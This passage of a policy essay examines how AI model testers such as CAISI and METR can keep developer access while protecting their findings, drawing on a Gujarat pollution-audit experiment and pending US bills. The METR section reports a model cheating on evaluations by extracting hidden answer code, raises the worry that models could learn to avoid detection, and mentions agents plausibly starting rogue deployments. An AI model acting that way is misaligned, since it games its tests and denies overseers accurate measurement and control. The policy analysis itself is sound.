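Developers could leave the study without readers learning of it. This matters a lot because, as in the earlier illustration of access, the developers with the most to lose have the most reason to drop out. All four companies stayed until the end of the study. METR concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but couldn't have made them hard to shut down.

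METR has no promotion mandate, but it has described in its own work the kind of softening that people fear from one. It wrote that its need for good relationships had affected the design of the study and some smaller decisions, such as how hard it resisted redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to its main conclusions, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

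The same caution applies to what METR's staff say in public. Under its confidentiality rules, staff should base any comment about a developer on public information and avoid blanket statements about what that developer's models can or can't do (METR, 2026). They refer to unreleased models by code names such as "playful-panda," and only the researchers directly involved know which developer's model it is. They also avoid confirming that they don't have access to a model, because that would narrow down which ones they do have. These precautions are sensible, but they keep outsiders from learning much from METR's silence.

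Still, METR has published many findings that are unfavorable to developers. It reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on its tests more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. In one case the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Because of the cheating, METR could not reliably measure the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR got about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. It published all three estimates and said none was robust.

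METR then concluded that the model was probably not far beyond its rivals, partly on the basis of benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. So even an evaluator that writes its own conclusions may depend on the developer for some of the evidence. METR also found it reassuring that the model's bad behavior had been discovered, because this suggested that OpenAI could catch worse problems. It gave its reasoning and added that it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved less, since that model could have learned to avoid detection. Both points help answer a reader who suspects METR of generous framing.

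METR has also criticized Anthropic. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR wrote that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the conclusion that the risk of its models automating research with catastrophic results was very low. Anthropic continued to share its work with METR afterward. METR's *Updates* lists a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model that September and further reviews, of a new Anthropic risk report, in October and November.

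METR can also show readers where confidentiality affected its work. After reviewing an unredacted version of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) commented on what the company had removed from the public version and explained how its own review had changed between two versions. After OpenAI reviewed another of METR's reports, METR staff member Lucas Sato listed what had been removed, including some longer extracts from a model's reasoning. He said that none of the removals had affected METR's conclusions or tone. Outsiders still have to trust him about that, but they know more than they would if METR had said nothing.

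METR's publication record suggests that dependence on developers for access is not the only reason for CAISI's silence about American models. METR lists 15 model evaluation reports through September 2026. It worked with developers on 12 of them, all about American models, and had no company involvement in the other three, all about Chinese models. CAISI's access follows the same pattern, yet METR kept reporting on American models and CAISI stopped. Political control is a likely additional reason CAISI stopped, and the promotion mandate is another.

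But METR and CAISI do different work. METR mostly measures how well models write software and act on their own, and publishing such results is safer than publishing a way to get a model's help with a pathogen. METR also depends on its reputation. If it stopped publishing, donors and researchers would have little reason to support it, while CAISI can stay useful to other agencies without publishing anything. In August 2026, METR said it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it may also be better able than CAISI to withstand a developer's anger.

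### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

An experiment in India provides much stronger evidence about dependence than any of these histories. Since 1996, heavily polluting plants in Gujarat have had to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution regulator, and each plant normally chooses and pays its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how the researchers worked with the regulator to change this arrangement for 233 randomly chosen plants, while 240 others stayed under the old rules.

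Under the new rules the researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor it had to use. They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Plants under the old rules reported paying about 24,000, which was less than a proper audit usually cost. Engineers from independent colleges rechecked 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, so an auditor earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit depending on how closely the readings matched the engineers'.

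The old system produced false data. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but the engineers found that 59% did. Auditors put 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the engineers found only 19% in that range. The low price of audits suggests that some auditors hadn't taken the readings.

The researchers also compared the two groups across all the main pollutants. The percentages here come from adding up their estimates.

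| | Old rules | New rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Readings that auditors reported as within the limit | 85% | 67% |
| Readings that engineers found within the limit | 56% | 62% |
| Excess in the auditors' reports | 29 points | 5 points |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more honestly under the new ones, so better auditors don't explain the change.

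About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than the other group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. A few extremely dirty plants in the other group account for part of that difference, and capping the highest readings reduced the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

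The experiment can't show which of the new rules mattered most, because every plant in the group got all of them. Auditors reported noticeably higher pollution when they began to be paid for accuracy, so that change probably helped. But the rules seem to depend on each other. If nobody checked the readings, an auditor could take the higher pay without reporting more accurately, and checks would achieve less if the plant could still hire a more lenient auditor the next year. Duflo and colleagues estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300, though they called the numbers far from definitive.

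The auditors in this experiment falsified their reports because they depended on the companies they audited, and most of the falsification stopped when the researchers reduced that dependence. This is strong evidence that dependence alone can corrupt findings. It doesn't show that a promotion mandate is harmless, because nobody in the experiment had one.

Developers don't pay CAISI's staff and can't hire a more lenient version of it. But they can refuse to be tested, and randomly assigning testers wouldn't prevent that. Even in Gujarat, where the regulator could close a plant for not submitting an audit, about 30% of plants submitted none in a typical year. The researchers saw signs that, under the old rules, these included especially dirty plants.

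The cleaner water in Gujarat also depended on enforcement power. Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities over 70% of the time when its own inspectors found pollution at more than 10 times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when a plant was just over the limit.

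## Ways to keep access and protect the findings

The Gujarat reform made audits more honest without changing anyone's mission, and many of the remedies proposed for the American center would also leave its mission alone. They concern which department it belongs to, what it may keep secret, and who else can examine the models. Most are in bills that Congress hasn't passed.

### Moving the tester

The Commerce Department's mission is to "create the conditions for economic growth and opportunity for all communities." Two people told Transformer that some lawmakers think this could conflict with the center's safety work and have considered moving the center to the Energy, War or State Department. Moving it would mainly protect the publication and wording of its findings, because the center would no longer answer to a secretary whose main job is to help American business.

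The bills in Congress are more cautious. H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, keeps the center in NIST but provides for a study of moving it elsewhere in Commerce or making it a separate agency there. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) says the secretary "may" conduct the study, so a secretary who wants to keep the center can skip it, although Transformer describes the bill as calling for the study. The questions listed for the study don't include a move to another department.

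Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a bolder plan in the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft in the U.S. House of Representatives. The commerce secretary would set up the center and appoint its director without going through the head of NIST. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the center would also certify private organizations to audit large developers. The draft would authorize ten times the center's current budget, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

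The money would help, but it doesn't seem to justify the move for anyone worried about promotion. NIST has promotional aims, but it is a laboratory with its own review procedures, and the boldest claims about DeepSeek in 2025 came from the commerce secretary, not from NIST's staff. The draft would bring the testers closer to the secretary. It would also direct the center to "accelerate the secure innovation and adoption" of AI, while the center's current mission includes no duty to increase domestic adoption.

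Other departments have conflicts too. The Energy Department has national security expertise and, according to Transformer, a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. It also descends partly from the Atomic Energy Commission, which Congress split up, giving licensing to a new regulator and research and development to an agency that later became part of the department. The State Department's diplomats already argue for American companies abroad, so a finding that a foreign regulator could use would be about as awkward there as in Commerce.

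The center could lose access if it moved to the War Department. Anthropic kept cooperating with CAISI while it was in a dispute with the Pentagon, but it might be less willing to hand an unreleased model to an office that reports to the Pentagon.

A security department might also replace promotion with secrecy. The halt to CAISI's reports in June 2026 suggests that officials who give more weight to security may also want less published. But Transformer reports that a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British communications intelligence agency, became UK AISI's interim director in 2025, and the institute kept publishing. This shows that testers can work closely with intelligence officials and still publish. It is weaker evidence of what would happen if a security agency controlled publication, because the institute belongs to a science department.

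MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a bill that Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, introduced with Mike Lawler, a Republican, in November 2026. It would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to certain models before release. The agency would have 30 days to evaluate each model, with a possible 30-day extension. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before deploying the model, but they could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

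Gottheimer's bill would end the tester's reliance on voluntary access, because developers couldn't refuse testing. But it would also give the tester enforcement power, which would increase the traditional danger of a promotion mandate, that leniency could put a bad model on the market. MeriTalk's account of the bill mentions no duty to publish the results. The Trump administration's June order, by contrast, expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance.

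Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed has proposed an independent AI safety agency, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). This would separate testing from the host department's promotional aims, but the new agency would still need legal power or the developers' consent to see unreleased models. Senator Mark Warner, another Democrat, wants NIST to lead model testing and verification instead.

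### What H.R. 9363 would put into law

CAISSI exists because commerce secretaries have chosen to have it. H.R. 9363, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), would give it a basis in law. In the bill as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, the center's stated purpose is to "ensure continued United States leadership" in researching, developing and evaluating AI. The committee's version lists leadership as one of three activities, alongside measuring risks and helping government and outside groups exchange information about them.

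The committee's text has a milder promotion mandate than the current one. It omits the duty to oppose foreign regulation and the goal of dominating international standards. It also requires the center to evaluate American systems as well as those of foreign adversaries, so officials could no longer point to a list of priorities that singles out Chinese models. But the bill doesn't forbid the secretary from keeping the old duties, and the director could take any other action needed to support American leadership. Ending the mandate would require adding a sentence that removes it.

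Transformer argues that a legal basis would help insulate CAISI from political influence. It would make CAISI harder to abolish, at least until the law expired after five years. The White House would also have to include CAISI's director in any interagency process it convened on AI policy, and the director could send assessments straight to the National Security Council. That would have helped in June 2026, when a White House memo on AI threats left CAISI out.

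The bill does less to protect the people who run the center. The commerce secretary would appoint the director, who would have no fixed term and no protection against dismissal, so officials could again force out a director after four days. The director "may" publish evaluations "as the Director determines appropriate", which formally gives the decision to the right person, but a director who can be dismissed at any time may still do what the White House asks.

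The bill sets no deadline for publishing and doesn't require the center to report how many evaluations it hasn't published. It does require the center to follow the review procedures that NIST's laboratories use for publications, where the director considers this practicable. Such a review could catch overstatements by the center's staff, but it wouldn't apply to a statement by the secretary.

The confidentiality clause matters most for access. Anything a developer gives the center under the bill would be exempt from public records requests, and the center couldn't publish it without the developer's consent. No federal, state, local or tribal government could use it to regulate the developer's related activities. This would reassure a company that fears its testers will pass what they learn to regulators, without making the testers promote anything.

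The bill doesn't define "information", so it's unclear who would control a test result. A developer clearly provides its documents and its unreleased model, but it's less clear whether it also provides the score that the center's staff get when they attack that model. If the score counts as information the developer provided, every developer could veto findings about its unreleased models. The center could still test the public version and publish those results, because it doesn't need the developer's help for that. Congress could avoid the problem by specifying that the staff's own measurements belong to the center, though some developers might then hand over less.

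The ban on regulatory use could also make findings less useful. The Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026 after hearing about a flaw from Amazon. If Anthropic had told the center about the same flaw in confidence, the bill might have stopped the department from acting on it. Officials could be freer to act on a tip from a company's rival than on what their own testers had learned.

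The House Science Committee approved the bill 29 to 0 in late June 2026. According to the committee, members added work on AI agents, on explaining how models reach their outputs, and on trends in AI systems that do AI research by themselves. None of these additions deals with publication or confidentiality.

Members disagreed more about money than about the center's mission. Obernolte offered an amendment to raise the authorized $20 million a year to $100 million, then withdrew it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted more money but worried about endangering the bill. According to Transformer, the $20 million figure comes from a ceiling set by House appropriators.

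The bill had not reached the House floor by September 17, when Obernolte told an industry conference that its provisions might go into a combined bill in time for a December vote (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the new Congress begins in January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. The bill has support from both parties, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) found it unclear what form the new majority's AI policy would take.

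### Rules for publishing

H.R. 9363 leaves publication to the director, so firmer rules would need an amendment or a decision by the center itself. Other institutions already follow rules that could be adapted.

CAISSI could register each test before running it and name the model, the risk and the main measure. Officials couldn't then drop an awkward result without leaving a visible gap. Medical researchers register drug trials for this reason. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large, government-funded trials of treatments for heart disease. Of those published before 2000, 17 of 30 found a benefit on the main outcome. After 2000, when researchers had to register that outcome in advance, only 2 of 25 did. Other changes in medicine may explain part of the drop.

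Registration could reduce the center's access because competitors would learn from a public entry that an unreleased model exists. The center could avoid this by filing the entry confidentially with Congress and publishing it on the day of the model's release. Publishing the rules for choosing which models and risks to test would also help. House Republicans have proposed something similar for a board that would investigate major cyber incidents, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. The board would have no enforcement power, but it would need published criteria for selecting cases and a majority vote to open one.

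A fixed publication deadline would make it harder to hold back a finished report until nobody cares about the model. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in software from Google and other companies, normally gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. It can't order anyone to fix anything, so the deadline provides the pressure. But Project Zero mostly studies software it can get without permission, whereas a developer facing the same deadline might refuse to let CAISSI test its model.

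The center could reduce the damage from each finding by waiting to publish it until the developer had fixed the flaw, up to a time limit, and by leaving out the details of the attack. In the earlier arithmetic on access, halving that damage brought every developer back. Waiting for a fix is honest, since readers still learn that the flaw existed. A few flaws might take longer to fix than any reasonable limit, so the rule would need an exception, which officials could abuse unless they had to justify it in writing.

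Developers also need a chance to correct mistakes in the findings. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) sends a draft to the agency it has audited, usually allows up to 30 days for comments, and publishes written comments with the final report. The agency can object but can't stop publication. CAISSI could follow the same process with developers, while letting them remove real trade secrets. CAISSI might lose little access by doing this, since four companies stayed in METR's 2026 study of their internal agents without a right to approve its text.

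The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that grew out of the Great American AI Act draft, offers the best model for handling results that stay secret, though it covers reports by private auditors, not by CAISSI. A developer may remove material from the public version of a report only for listed reasons, such as trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The public version must describe what kind of material is missing and why. Federal officials or participating state attorneys general who think a deletion goes too far can ask for a review, which the Commerce Department has 30 days to finish.

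CAISSI could publish the same kind of explanation for each test it completed without releasing a result. This would do a developer little harm if the explanation revealed nothing about the flaw. But officials could write "national security" every time, so someone outside the Commerce Department and the White House would have to be cleared to check the explanations against the files. The GAO would be a natural choice. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department itself would review the deletions, which is a weak safeguard if the worry is that Commerce wants to protect the industry.

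Keeping political statements separate from findings would barely reduce a testing body's access. The White House budget office requires federal statistical agencies to announce release dates in advance and keep their press releases neutral about policy. Politicians who want to comment have to put out their own statements. Under a similar rule, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could still have declared that American AI dominates, but in a separate statement rather than in the second paragraph of the announcement of CAISI's findings on DeepSeek.

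These rules protect the finding better than they protect the person responsible for it. In August 2025 President Trump fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after a weak jobs report. The bureau had already published the numbers on schedule, but the firing gave her successor reason to be nervous about the next report.

### Evaluators from outside

Another way to protect findings is to have another organization test the same models. If CAISSI called a model's safeguards strong and a private evaluator found a serious flaw in them, people could ask the center what it had missed. This works only if the private evaluator is less beholden to the industry than the government is.

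The FRONTIER Act would require the biggest developers to hire an "independent verification organization", a private auditor licensed by the Commerce Department. It would cover companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. The auditor would check whether the company was controlling catastrophic risks, including risks from models it used only internally, and would report at least every six months.

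The developer would have to provide unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and a violation could cost up to $1 million a day. The auditor would have to describe any significant limit on its access. It would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't ask for a more favorable draft before officials saw the original. The developer would publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. Auditors would have better access and firmer publication rules than CAISSI has.

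But the developer would still choose its auditor, much as plants in Gujarat did under the old rules.

| | Gujarat's reformed audits | FRONTIER Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who chooses the auditor | The researchers, at random | The developer, from licensed organizations |
| Who pays | A central pool | The developer |
| Who rechecks the work | Engineers repeated 20% of readings | Commerce officials may order another assessment |
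| What a careless auditor risks | Lower pay in the second year | Losing its license |

A developer's freedom to choose its auditor matters most in borderline cases. Suppose each of five licensed auditors had an independent 50% chance of objecting to a safeguard. An auditor assigned at random would object half the time. If the developer could learn all five auditors' views before hiring one, it would face an objection only when all five objected, which would happen about 3% of the time (1 in 32). A real developer wouldn't know this much in advance, but it could learn which auditors were lenient and hire one of them. The Commerce Department would have to write conflict-of-interest rules, and the GAO would report each year on how independent the auditors were. Congress could go further by having officials assign auditors and pay them from a common fund.

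Fathom, a group that favors this system, argues in its statement on the bill that competing auditors can keep improving their methods and that the threat of losing a license will keep them honest. That threat could work if failures became visible quickly, but a catastrophic risk may go unnoticed for years, and a developer can reward leniency every time it hires an auditor. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, called the earlier draft's basic design "a step in the right direction" but wanted clearer accountability for the auditors, according to ITIF's *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

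The bill also leaves a promoter in charge of the auditors, because the official who licenses them would work for the commerce secretary. The standard they apply also includes some promotion, since a developer is managing risk acceptably if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An auditor would therefore have to consider the model's usefulness, which the developer will always be ready to argue for.

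The commerce secretary would also gain the power to suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, first for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of 90 days. This would give a department devoted to economic growth enforcement power over the AI industry, the same combination of promotion and enforcement that got the Atomic Energy Commission into trouble. The bill requires more openness than Anthropic got in June 2026. The secretary would have to show the developer the information behind an order, hold a hearing if the developer asked for one in time, and publish every final order with an explanation of anything removed. A lenient secretary could still avoid these requirements by not issuing an order.

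LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republicans and three Democrats as sponsors, and Crowell & Moring counted 11 co-sponsors by November. According to Saxena, Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said at the September conference that outside auditing already had support from both large developers and safety advocates. The biggest dispute is over a separate provision that would stop states from imposing their own rules on developers in the same areas.

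Some companies have promised access without waiting for a law. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators inside a company could see things that a government tester with a few weeks' access to a finished model would miss, such as how the company uses its models before release. They would also be beyond the reach of a commerce secretary or White House official who wanted to suppress a report.

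However, the Associated Press points out that the companies could limit what these evaluators see or stop using them. An embedded evaluator would probably feel even more pressure than METR did to stay on good terms with the company. A company could make its pledge more credible by publishing the evaluators' terms and promising to announce when one leaves and to let that evaluator explain why. These steps would not reduce evaluators' access at a developer that intended to keep its word.

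Private evaluators could also make the government's role harder to define. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked the Associated Press what role government testing would play if the largest companies were setting up their own evaluations or hiring outsiders. A developer might decide it had been tested enough and refuse CAISI access. Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. For example, a private evaluator can find out whether a model explains how to make a pathogen, but may not know which steps have been holding back a hostile state.
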